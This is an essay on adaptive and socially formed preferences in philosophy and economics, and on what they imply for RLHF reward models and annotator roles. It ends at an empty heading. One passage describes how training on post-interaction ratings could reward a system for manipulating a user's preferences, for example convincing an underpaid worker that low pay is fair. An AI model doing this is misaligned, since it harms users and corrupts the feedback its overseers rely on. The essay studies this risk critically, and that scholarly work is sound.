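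Hirschman was building on the economist Amartya Sen, who had stated the idea more formally in 1977. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) recounts that John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings of the options, one subjective and one ethical. Sen thought this was an advance, but two rankings don't determine what a person should do when they conflict, so he proposed a ranking of rankings. For example, a man may rank steak above lentils and still rank a vegetarian's ordering of foods above his own.

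Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, makes the most damaging objection to Frankfurt's version. Second-order desires are just more desires, and they have no special authority unless the person also identifies with them. Adding a third level would raise the same question. The citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World*, who are trained from childhood to enjoy their place in society, might approve of every desire they have. Watson prefers to base freedom on practical judgement, but he concedes that conditioning is equally a problem for his own account.

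Watson also notes that Frankfurt puts no limit on what a second-order desire can be about, so two people can both be persons in Frankfurt's sense and share no values. A hermit, for example, can want to want less. The claim that people judge their wants by shared values therefore depends on Hirschman's observation about argument, and is probably true of many metapreferences but not all.

### Other people's wants and expectations

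In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. He didn't think this described real people, whom he considered "impure" egoists. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, asked why economists had kept an assumption that one of its founders thought false. Edgeworth had contrasted self-interest with concern for everybody, but Sen points out that people also respond to the claims of families, friends, local communities and social classes.

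In the theory of revealed preference, a person who picks $x$ when $y$ was available reveals a preference for $x$. Utility is then any set of numbers that puts the chosen options higher. Under this definition, a saint and a miser both maximise their own utility as long as their choices are consistent. Sen calls this an "enchanted world of definitions" and argues that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, only one of which is the person's own welfare.

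Sen distinguishes two ways other people can affect a choice. With sympathy, another person's suffering makes me feel worse, so relieving it also helps me. Sen therefore regards action from sympathy as egoistic in an important sense. With commitment, I act because I think something is wrong, even if acting leaves me worse off. Peacock (2019) finds two types of sympathy in Sen's essay, being affected by another's situation and sympathy that leads to action, and treats the first as more basic.

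In Sen's example, two boys have a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he has. This reply works if the first boy would have taken the small apple because he cared more about his friend's pleasure than about the fruit, but not if he would have taken it out of politeness while still wanting the large one.

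Norms can also make the same person rank two things differently depending on what else is available. In a later essay, Sen described someone who wants as large a slice of cake as they can take without taking the largest. Offered a small and a medium slice, they take the small one. If a large slice is added, they take the medium one. This behaviour is familiar, but no single ranking of slices by size fits both choices.

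*The Rules We Live By* cites evidence that people sometimes follow norms without any obvious incentive or any commitment to what the norms stand for. They may follow a norm without thinking and still be able to give reasons afterwards.

An observer can easily misread conduct that follows a social code. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither confessed than if both did. If a code of loyalty keeps both silent, each may care only about his own sentence, but an observer could infer from their choices that each cares about the other's.

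A defender of fixed tastes has a strong reply. A utility function can easily represent sympathy by including the other person's welfare. The cake example also becomes consistent if we describe the options more fully, as "the medium slice when a larger one remains" and "the medium slice when it is the largest". On this view, people have one stable ranking of the fuller descriptions. Sen objects that a theory with this freedom can accommodate any behaviour. It predicts nothing until somebody specifies which social details matter, and those details then provide most of the explanation.

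Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with Sen that one shouldn't infer preferences directly from choices, and that preferences are complex and depend on context. But he thinks economists need only one concept of preference, and a careful analysis of the many factors that determine it. This disagreement is mostly about how to organise the theory. On either view, a choice someone makes around other people is weak evidence of what they would want in different company.

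### Wants that shrink to fit the options

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in "Sour Grapes" (1982) to describe adaptive preferences, which change to match the options a person has. Wanting what one can't get is painful. A person can escape the pain by ceasing to want it, usually without deciding to. Contentment may then reflect a lack of alternatives. Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a good policy if a lack of options has already shaped those wants.

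He distinguishes adaptation from similar processes. A Stoic who deliberately trains herself to want less is planning her character, typically by finding more to like in what she has. Adaptation tends to make people devalue what they can't have, often more than necessary. An employee who loses a promotion and concludes that his superiors fear his ability has misread the facts, which is wishful thinking. If he instead decides that the top job isn't worth having, his preference has adapted.

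The hardest distinction is between adaptation and learning. Elster discusses Sen's example of farm workers who are reluctant to move to the city for higher pay. Suppose 100 of them all prefer the countryside while they live there, and all prefer the city after a year in it. If they go home and still prefer the city, they have learned something, and it makes sense to give their new preference more weight. If they go home and prefer the countryside again, their preference depends only on where they live, and they would vote unanimously to stay in either place. Elster concludes that a utilitarianism based only on rankings fails in this second case, because the same people's rankings support both outcomes. A utilitarian who could measure total satisfaction could still compare the two lives, but would have to defend the measurement.

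Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to severe deprivation. Sen argued that very poor people may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, and will then look better off than they are if we measure welfare by happiness or satisfied desires. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only a few per cent of the widows did, although widows generally had harder lives. The survey is striking evidence that people adjust to hardship, but the widows were reporting a belief about their health, so by Elster's distinction it is better evidence of altered perception than of altered wants.

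Nussbaum's example in *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes something closer to a preference. Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in Kerala, carried bricks on her head for years and was paid less than the men. Only men could rise to better-paid jobs. She didn't protest, because she took this to be how things were. Nussbaum responds to such cases with a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's surroundings, that she thinks a just state should secure whether or not people ask for them.

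Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), criticises treating people with bad options as incapable of choosing for themselves. A woman who eats less than her husband may want more food but fear losing his support, with nowhere else to go. In that case, her judgement is sound and she has made a reasonable bargain given her options. An outsider who sees only her choice can't tell whether she has made this bargain or has stopped wanting more food. Even if one of her preferences has adapted to her circumstances, her others aren't necessarily suspect.

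This is a serious objection to inferring that people's will is damaged because their lives are deprived, but a weaker objection to the existence of adaptation, which Khader accepts. By her definition, an adaptive preference conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, developed under bad conditions, and is one the person would probably change under better conditions or after scrutinising it. The definition needs an account of flourishing, as Nussbaum's list does, but Khader wants people from different cultures to work that account out together.

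### Power over what people want

Some theorists think other people help shrink a person's wants. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes starts with the most obvious form of power, which is winning an open conflict. A group can also keep an issue off the agenda so that it is never decided. Lukes adds that the "supreme exercise of power" may be to give people the desires one wants them to have, because then they have no grievance to raise. He lists control of information, the mass media and upbringing as everyday ways of doing this.

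To establish such power, one has to show that people would have wanted something else without it. Lukes discusses Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, while Gary, where one company dominated, did not act until 1962. Crenson attributes much of the delay to the company's reputation for power, since it hardly had to intervene. The comparison suggests what Gary might have done without the company's power, but the towns may have differed in other ways. Some Gary residents may also have wanted clean air but cared more about their jobs. Lukes places the case on the border between keeping an issue off the agenda and shaping what people want.

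The French Marxist Louis Althusser made a more sweeping claim than Lukes in a 1970 essay on ideology. He argued that schools, churches and families train people to recognise themselves in particular roles, much as someone in the street turns round when a policeman calls "Hey, you there!" People then do what the social order requires of their own accord. On this view the same process produces both the person and their wants, so there is no earlier self whose real wants somebody has distorted. This makes Althusser's claim much harder to test than Lukes's. If upbringing shapes every want completely, we can't use people's undistorted wants as a standard.

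Elster explains the same contentment differently. He thinks subjects become content with little because constant frustration would be unbearable. Their contentment benefits their rulers, but that benefit doesn't explain why they are content. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he doubts that rulers can deliberately implant beliefs and desires in their subjects. If Elster is right, an oppressive system may need no propaganda to keep people quiet, although somebody still had to restrict their options.

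People who don't complain may still be discontented. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott collected evidence that subordinate people defer in public and complain or mock in private. A researcher who interviews farm labourers in front of the landlord will learn little about what they want. The claim that power shapes people's wants is therefore most convincing when there is evidence of a specific influence, such as censorship, and when the wants people express, even in private, change once that influence ends.

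### Reasons instead of totals

"The Market and the Forum" (Elster, 1986) discusses several theorists' view that a public decision shouldn't simply add up what people want. A shopper's wants may be all that matter because he chooses mainly for himself, but a citizen helps choose rules for everybody, and "I want it" gives the others no reason to accept them. People who argue in public have to appeal to considerations others could share. In doing so, they may drop wants they can't defend, or even come to believe reasons they first gave for show.

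Suppose a council asks 100 women whether they want an evening school, and 80 say no. If the council only adds up preferences, it will decide against the school. In a discussion, the other 20 can ask why. Some of the 80 may have no interest in classes. Others may expect their husbands to object, or know of no employer nearby who would hire an educated woman. The total is the same whatever the reasons, but only lack of interest is a straightforward argument against the school.

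In "Preferences and Politics" (1991), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein lists several grounds on which a democracy may depart from people's private wants. One is that people hold aspirations as citizens that they don't act on as consumers. Someone who watches only light entertainment may still vote to fund serious broadcasting. Another is that some wants have adapted to unjust conditions. Sunstein also argues that governments can't remain neutral by taking preferences as given, because the law has already affected those preferences. People often demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to acquire it. What a town seems willing to pay for clean air can therefore depend on whether the law first gave residents a right to clean air or the factory a right to pollute.

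### Social origins, paternalism and unequal discussion

A critic can reply that every preference has a social history. Schools teach people to value literacy, and parents who hate injustice raise children who hate it too. If a social origin discredited the labourer's acceptance of low pay, it would equally discredit the reformer's demand for equal pay. The reply shows that a preference's social origin is not by itself a reason to ignore it.

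The better arguments avoid that move. Elster objects to a particular process, Nussbaum to what people are left without, and Khader to a combination of the two. Elster admits that he has no general test for whether a want is autonomous, but he offers a partial one. If a person wants to do something and knows that they are free to do it or not, a lack of alternatives can't have produced the want, though manipulation or habit still could have.

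The charge of paternalism is harder to answer, because somebody has to decide whose wants are adaptive, and that person has usually had more education and money than the people they are judging. Stigler and Becker put the economist's version bluntly in their analysis of heroin, arguing that if users correctly foresaw the harm and took the drug anyway, preventing them makes them worse off by their own standards. That condition is demanding, and an addict who started at 15 probably doesn't meet it, but many people whose wants are called adaptive do understand their situation.

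Responses to the diagnosis differ in how much they interfere with people's choices. Opening an optional school overrides no one, though taxpayers must fund it. Forcing a woman to leave a marriage she says she wants to keep interferes far more. Elster suggests letting people try alternatives without committing to them, so that they can form better-informed preferences. He thinks even this has a drawback, because people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would make a better-informed choice about where to live but would have less character.

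Public discussion has the same difficulties because it takes place within the same social relations. In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders cites research finding that men talked more than women on American juries and that jurors of higher status were more likely to become foremen. If the evening school comes up at a meeting the husbands attend, the women who expect objections may say they are too busy. And if Lukes is right that power can prevent grievances from arising, participants may have no grievance to raise.

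Elster raises several of these problems himself. Discussion takes time, may end in conformity rather than agreement, and often leaves people divided, so they still have to vote. An evening's discussion may also do worse than either a quick vote or a much longer debate. Deliberation is therefore unlikely to replace adding up preferences. It can improve what people know before they vote, and a secret ballot afterwards protects those who felt unable to speak.

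### Stable and still adaptive

Socially formed preferences can still be stable, even if all these claims are true. A taste in clothes that follows fashion may change every year, but the labourer who accepts lower pay may give the same answer for 30 years because the conditions that shaped it haven't changed. A person under no social pressure can also waver between two flavours of jam. Sen notes that when someone's choices do change, the lapse of time makes it difficult to tell inconsistency from a new taste.

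Asking people again under the same conditions can't detect an adaptive preference. Researchers have to change the options, or find people whose options have changed, and see whether the preference changes too. A preference that stays the same when a real alternative is available is less likely to be adaptive, although it may still be habit. If the preference does change, researchers also need to check whether it changes back when the alternative disappears, because if it doesn't, the person may just have learned something.

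Research on American soldiers in the Second World War illustrates that a change in people's options can reveal a lot about their preferences but is hard to interpret. Soldiers in branches with better chances of promotion were more frustrated with the promotion system. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to frequent promotions raising hopes too high. Elster suggests that soldiers with poor prospects may instead have stopped wanting promotion, and that better prospects made them want it again. If he is right, monthly surveys in a branch with few promotions would have found soldiers equally content each time until the army began promoting more of them.

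## What does the social formation of preferences imply for reward models?

Lambert and colleagues applied this debate to RLHF. They write that a minority of economists consider preferences prohibitively difficult to measure, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's. They cite Hirschman for this view, which they say treats individual preferences as "always embedded within larger social relations". If so, the accuracy of any preference model depends on the task people were given and its setting. They note that RLHF doesn't reflect this view.

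Hirschman's argument supports only part of this. He objected to treating people as isolated individuals, but he had a way of observing metapreferences, by looking for changes in behavior. His point about arguing over values is also narrower than the claim that all preferences are always embedded in social relations. That broader claim and the conclusion about preference models seem to come from Lambert and colleagues, so they need separate support.

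### Three presumptions behind RLHF

Lambert and colleagues distinguish assumptions, which academic theories state, from presumptions, which practitioners rely on without stating. Three of the presumptions they identify matter here.

One presumption behind reward models is that a reward function remains a good target even though preferences shift over time and between contexts. Lambert and colleagues ask whether judging many examples in a row changes a rater's preferences, and whether choices made at work apply to the people who use the model. Random shifts usually do limited harm, but the presumption fails if the setting shifts most raters' preferences in the same direction.

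Reward models also assume that pairwise choices can serve as a basis for human values. But a row of data doesn't show how hard the prompt was or how good the two responses were on average, and one response wins even if both are bad. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) adds that a preference ordering doesn't include reasons. Someone may value honesty because it makes trust possible, but the ordering contains only the resulting preference.

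The third is that one model can represent many people by combining and comparing their utilities. The usual theoretical support is a theorem of John Harsanyi's, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, summarise. Suppose that every person and the AI system satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that all the people have the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever everybody prefers. The system's utility for an outcome $x$ must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

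$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. He argued separately that they should be equal, based on what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. RLHF doesn't compute this weighted sum of utilities, because a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. Even if it did, the sum would include each person's utility regardless of what had shaped it.

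Lambert and colleagues present these presumptions as blind spots and open questions but don't test them. Suppose an underpaid worker asks a chatbot whether to request a raise. One reply encourages the worker to ask and explains how to prepare, and the other recommends waiting until the employer offers. The rater has learned not to ask, after years in jobs where asking for more money did no good, and picks the second reply.

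### The choice also reflects the rater's position

The rater may have picked the cautious reply because it was better written, because they correctly judged that asking is risky, or because they no longer think of higher pay as something to want. All three reasons produce the same row of data. Edelman and colleagues similarly point out that putting a career before relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure.

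A developer could try to separate a reply's quality from the rater's position. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in quality between the encouraging and the cautious reply, and let $\delta_g$ be the effect of belonging to group $g$. The chance that a rater in that group picks the encouraging reply is then

$$P(\text{encouraging}\mid g)=\sigma(\Delta+\delta_g)$$

Suppose 70% of raters who have negotiated their pay choose the encouraging reply, compared with 30% of raters who have learned not to ask. The sums are then 0.85 and −0.85. The replies might be equally good, with each group's experience shifting its choices by 0.85 in opposite directions. Or the encouraging reply might be better by 0.85, with only the second group's experience affecting its choices. Or the cautious reply might be better, and the first group overconfident.

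These explanations predict the same choices, so we can't tell which is right, however much data we collect. The comparisons show that the groups differ by 1.69, but not which group, if either, judges the replies accurately. An ordinary preference dataset doesn't show even that difference, because it doesn't record the raters' experience. If 70% of the raters have learned not to ask, the cautious reply wins 58% of the votes, and the reward model scores it higher.

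Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise alignment methods for treating preferences as static and asocial, but they don't regard all social influence as contamination. A parent's concern for a child depends on another person, and a feminist's wish to uphold equality depends on a norm. Removing every social influence would remove these preferences too, so it wouldn't solve the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling how people's preferences depend on one another, but point out that such a model wouldn't show which influences are acceptable.

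There is little direct evidence of how much raters' circumstances affect their choices between chatbot replies. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite surveys about corruption instead. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people often get jobs through personal connections. Kazeev and Phan call these preferences rational adaptations to bad institutions. The bribery answers concern values, but the answers about jobs may only describe how people get hired.

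### Should every preference count?

A developer who knew exactly why the rater chose the cautious reply would still have to decide whether that choice should influence the system. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives three reasons why the preferences people reveal through their behaviour may be a poor basis for deciding what a system should do. People sometimes want things that harm them, perhaps because they are addicted or lack information. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some want to hurt others. Finally, people with few opportunities may come to want less. Gabriel concludes that a system that follows preferences could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

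He mostly considers one person directing one system, whereas RLHF applies a rater's preferences to other people. This strengthens his objection in the raise example. A developer who overrules people about their own lives can be accused of paternalism, but the rater here is judging advice for another worker, so respect for the rater's autonomy is no reason to advise that worker to wait. The developer may still be paternalistic towards the worker, who might also prefer not to ask.

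Gabriel considers using the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. Suppose the rater thinks one request in ten succeeds, when in fact five in ten do. If the rater switches to the encouraging reply after learning this, the original choice depended on a mistaken belief. If they still prefer the cautious reply, they may be sensibly avoiding a risk, or they may have stopped wanting more, and we can't tell which just by informing them. Gabriel also notes that well-informed people can still want to harm themselves or others. Edelman and colleagues argue that any such filter relies on judgements from outside the preferences, such as what counts as full information.

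Recruiting more raters, or more representative ones, doesn't solve this problem either. Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide, including a majority in some countries, believe a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly. A reward model that accurately represented views in those countries would favour replies that endorse the practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a model will learn to overlook demeaning content if most of its raters do.

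They suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most, partly because those people tend to know more about it. This makes sense for insults, because the targets often notice what others miss. It is less reliable for the raise, because the people most affected by low pay include those who have learned not to ask. A developer who recruited only underpaid workers might collect more votes for waiting. Experiencing a problem can both inform people about it and lower their expectations, so the developer would have to find out which effect is stronger.

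Gabriel's objection shows that a rater's preference alone doesn't justify a system's behaviour, but not which preferences to exclude. He also considers basing the system on people's interests, such as health, security and education, which most accounts of well-being include. That would give the worker's income some weight whatever the rater had learned to accept. It wouldn't settle how to weigh higher pay against the risk of losing the job, or the worker's claims against other people's. Gabriel therefore prefers principles that people with different moral beliefs could regard as fair, and asks who has the right to choose them.

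### When the system changes what people want

The worker may want something different after reading the reply. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, provides a formal way to describe this. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $T$ for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them:

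$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

Each $\theta$ in the set $\Theta$ stands for preferences the person might have, and $R_\theta$ is the reward function for those preferences. The system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world, and the same event can have different rewards under different values of $\theta$.

We can write the raise example in this form, with invented ratings. The worker starts out reluctant to ask.

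| Reply | Rating by a reluctant worker | Rating by a willing worker | The worker afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage a request | −1 | 3 | Willing |
| Recommend waiting | 2 | −2 | Reluctant |
| Give no advice | 0 | 0 | Reluctant |

If we judge the replies by the worker's initial preferences, the reply that recommends waiting is best, with a rating of 2. If we judge each reply by the preferences the worker has after receiving it, the reply that encourages a request is best, with a rating of 3. The worker's preferences don't determine whether we should use the initial preferences or the later ones.

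Judging replies by later preferences rewards manipulation, even though it may look better here. Suppose another reply could convince the worker that the low pay is fair, and the worker would then rate that reply 4. A system trained on later ratings would choose that reply over encouraging the worker to ask for higher pay, and would get a high rating by making the worker easier to satisfy.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a cautious rule proposed by Carroll and colleagues. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function. In the table, encouragement fails because the reluctant worker rates it below zero, and waiting fails because the willing worker does. Only giving no advice passes. Kanwal and Tran point out that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would probably recommend inaction in many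 real situations.

Whether a system has an incentive to change people's preferences depends on how the developer trains it. According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and colleagues' analysis shows that RLHF favours the preferences people have after an interaction. But in the standard setup that Lambert and colleagues describe, each training episode ends after one response, so changing what a rater will want next week does not increase the policy's reward, although making a weak answer persuasive still can. The incentive to change preferences is probably stronger when a developer trains a system on users' ratings over long conversations.

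The target can also move when the system has no incentive to move it. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the cautious reply, the two replies are equally likely under the reference model, and the developer trains the policy with $\beta=0.1$. By the formula for the ideal policy, the share of cautious replies is

$$\frac{0.6^{1/\beta}}{0.6^{1/\beta}+0.4^{1/\beta}}\approx 0.98$$

Suppose also that a fifth of the people who read a reply adopt its view, and the others keep their own. The share who prefer caution rises from 60% to 68%. If the developer collects new comparisons from these people and repeats the process twice, the share rises to 74% and then 79%. This happens because the trained policy is more one-sided than the people whose choices it learned from. With $\beta=1$, the policy would give the cautious reply 60% of the time, and the split wouldn't change.

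The share of readers who adopt the advice is invented, and the available evidence doesn't give a realistic figure. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who deactivated Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. Both studies suggest that digital systems affect users at scale, but neither tested a chatbot trained with RLHF. Lambert and colleagues cite a more relevant study, which found that ChatGPT's moral advice influenced users' judgements, though this doesn't necessarily mean a lasting change in what they want.

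### Limits on a system's influence

Kanwal and Tran argue that developers can't avoid influencing preferences and should set limits on how they do it. They propose five constraints. A system shouldn't increase conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper values, or lead the person to an outcome they later regret. It shouldn't change a person's preferences too much or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

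To limit influence, they compare the person's expected preferences under the policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. At time $t$, the difference is

$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. The difference must stay below a limit at every step, and its total over time must stay below another.

If the baseline is no intervention, the worker would have remained reluctant, so successful encouragement counts as influence and silence doesn't. The constraint then preserves the reluctance that the worker's past jobs produced. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination. A different baseline, such as advice from a good careers adviser, would avoid this problem, but somebody would have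 to define good advice. Kanwal and Tran also leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits, so their proposal is a research programme rather than a method developers could use now.

Some of their other constraints are easier to apply. A reply could give the usual pay for the job, explain the risks and describe how to make a request, while leaving the decision to the worker. This would correct mistakes without telling the worker what to want. Neither reply the rater compared did this.

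### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with norms that fit their social role instead of with preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants. It helps people make informed choices when the options are hard to compare, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people's interests. The assistant still learns what each user wants, but the norms determine how it uses that information.

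These norms support the informative reply to the worker, but they don't settle how far the assistant should question the worker's belief if the worker says, "I don't deserve more." A good assistant might question that belief or accept the worker's judgement, so a developer would need a more detailed norm.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its norms, and they think agreeing on principles will be easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences. That seems plausible for broad principles such as not manipulating users. But employers and workers might disagree about how actively an assistant should help with pay claims, and people who have learned not to ask for raises may also ask for little in this negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that fair agreement requires suitable social and political conditions, which AI developers can't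 create alone.

If people can't agree, one proposal is to use norms that they would hypothetically accept. That avoids a deadlock, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever works out what people would accept. Under the same proposal, groups could use separate systems when those systems have little effect on outsiders, and everyone may at least agree on minimum safety standards.

### A fixed floor

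Kazeev and Phan object that negotiation could endorse harmful values if enough participants hold them. They would instead have developers train systems for competence within three fixed constraints: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A system that can't help without breaking a constraint should refuse. Within these constraints, a system can adapt to local customs and legitimate differences, such as whether people prefer direct or indirect communication.

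They defend the floor by arguing that each part can be tested without relying on public opinion. An auditor can test accuracy against forecasts and known facts, competence by a user's results, and honesty by comparing a model's stated confidence with its internal probabilities. They use "lawfulness" to mean predictable, uniformly applied rules rather than obedience to every statute. If a law requires a system to omit something, they think the system should omit as little as possible and disclose the omission where it can. If a law requires a false statement, they say no answer can satisfy the floor.

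The floor would rule out some bad advice, such as a cautious reply that falsely told the worker that asking for a raise is illegal, even if every rater liked it. But an honest recommendation to wait violates none of the three constraints. Competence doesn't clearly rule it out either, because Kazeev and Phan say the user's own goal determines which results count. If the worker's goal is to avoid trouble, waiting may be competent advice, even if that goal came from years of being refused.

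Somebody also has to choose the tests and decide how strictly to enforce them. Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of the floor with its reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They say that benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern such standards. Publishing the floor makes these decisions more visible than choices hidden in a preference dataset, but the people who run those institutions also have social positions that can influence their choices. An external test can show whether a pay figure is correct, but not whether a good adviser should encourage a reluctant worker.

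### A defence of current practice

Many comparisons don't involve adaptive preferences. If one reply to the worker gives the wrong minimum wage and the other the right one, raters with very different working lives should pick the correct reply once they check it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept reward models for limited tasks such as travel planning and mathematics homework, where people readily trade one value against another. They add that developers already mostly ask raters whether a response meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than what the raters want for themselves. On this view, the raters' choices are evidence about a standard, and describing RLHF as fitting a system to people's preferences is misleading.

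This reply addresses the objections to treating preferences as the ultimate target, but it doesn't make them reliable evidence. Raters are asked to judge which response is more helpful, not which they want, but the same experience can affect both. A rater who has learned not to ask may sincerely think that the cautious response is more helpful.

Another defence is that people can use a reward model to predict choices without endorsing them. This holds when the model is used only for prediction. An economist could use one to study how people with different jobs judge advice about pay, and would want it to predict adaptive preferences accurately. But training a policy on the model makes the system give the replies that the model scores highly, so a worker who asks about pay gets the advice that the raters favoured, even though the developer may not agree with them.

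A developer can keep prediction and policy separate by using the reward model for most prompts and applying a written standard where raters' circumstances seem to affect their verdicts. To find those prompts, the developer could give the same comparisons to raters with different experience and look for verdicts that differ between them. This test would identify the raise example if some raters had negotiated their pay successfully. It would miss preferences that every available rater had adapted in the same way, because their verdicts would agree.

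## Whose judgement are raters asked to give?

Developers who ask raters which of two replies is more helpful, or less offensive, rarely say whose standard to apply. A rater could answer as the company would, report what most people would think, or give their own answer as a vote. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that these are different tasks. A developer has to know which one it wants before it can sensibly recruit raters, write their instructions or check their work.

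### One joke, three roles

Suppose a user wants a joke for a wedding speech, and the model offers one about how stingy Scots are. The developer wants to know whether the joke is offensive.

If raters extend the developer's judgement, they should answer as its staff would if the staff had time to read every joke. The staff's own view is the standard, so they can overrule any rater they disagree with. If raters supply evidence, they know something the developer doesn't, and it would be irrational to ignore them. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether people in Glasgow use a word in the joke as a slur, or about a community's views, such as how many people would take offence. If raters have authority, their decision gives the developer a reason to act on it even when it thinks they are wrong, as a legislature's vote does.

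The table applies Coyne's recommendations to the joke.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | People who tend to agree with the developer | Does this joke break our policy? | Compare them with the developer's own answers | One verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this word a slur? | See whether raters agree | Usually one verdict |
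| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't expect agreement with the developer or among raters | The percentage who say yes |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to tell this joke? | Don't expect agreement with the developer or among raters | A fair voting rule |

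Suppose 30 out of 100 raters call the joke offensive. A developer that wants raters to apply its own policy can treat the 30 as mistaken and record a single verdict. A developer studying public opinion should record 30%, because a majority-vote label would erase the disagreement it wants to measure. If the raters have the authority to decide, the other 70 win under majority rule, unless the rules give extra weight to the people the joke is about. Coyne regards majority rule as the natural starting point, especially when people vote on many questions and can expect to win some of them.

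Coyne would treat offensiveness as a question about community views. The developer can decide whether the model has an excited or a neutral tone, while raters with relevant knowledge should judge whether a medication dose is correct. For political controversies, such as whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election, Coyne favours giving raters authority. Each kind of question would get its own raters and instructions. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh inoffensiveness against helpfulness, and Coyne replies that we can also ask which role raters should have in that decision. This is consistent, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement, because people can also disagree about which role raters should have.

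Authority is the hardest role to create. Coyne thinks that raters could acquire it if they were a random or representative group and the developer agreed to be bound by their judgements, as a government can set up an independent agency to supervise it. The comparison is a little generous, because the law often protects an agency, while a contractor can lose the work. One of Coyne's examples is jury learning, a 2022 method in which whoever runs the system chooses which groups decide and in what proportions, so the "jury" has only as much power as that person gives it.

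A developer can sometimes give raters more than one role. Similarly, people may accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how the jurors were chosen. But a developer can't give raters authority and also remove those who disagree with the developer.

### When a rater changes their answer

The right response to unstable answers also depends on the rater's role, though Coyne doesn't discuss them. Suppose a rater calls the joke offensive on Monday and harmless on Thursday. If the standard is a clear developer policy, one of those answers is an error. The developer can retrain the rater or give their answers less weight, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. It should also test its own staff. Ouyang and colleagues report that researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so on many items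 there may have been no single company view to extend.

For questions of fact, more raters can compensate for random errors if each is right more often than not. If each of five raters independently has a 70% chance of being right, their majority is right 84% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority is right 41% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

More raters don't help in the same way when the developer wants to know what share of a community takes offence. Suppose 20% of people really do find the joke offensive, but every answer has a 20% chance of coming out the wrong way. The share of raters who call it offensive will then be

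$$0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.2=32\%$$

however many of them the developer asks. Repeating some questions would let the developer estimate the error rate and correct the figure.

If raters have the authority to decide, the developer shouldn't exclude those who waver, just as elections count the votes of people who made up their minds that morning. But a 52 to 48 vote that might go the other way next week is a weak reason to bind anyone to the result. The panel could discuss the joke and vote again, or require a larger majority.

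### OpenAI's 40 contractors

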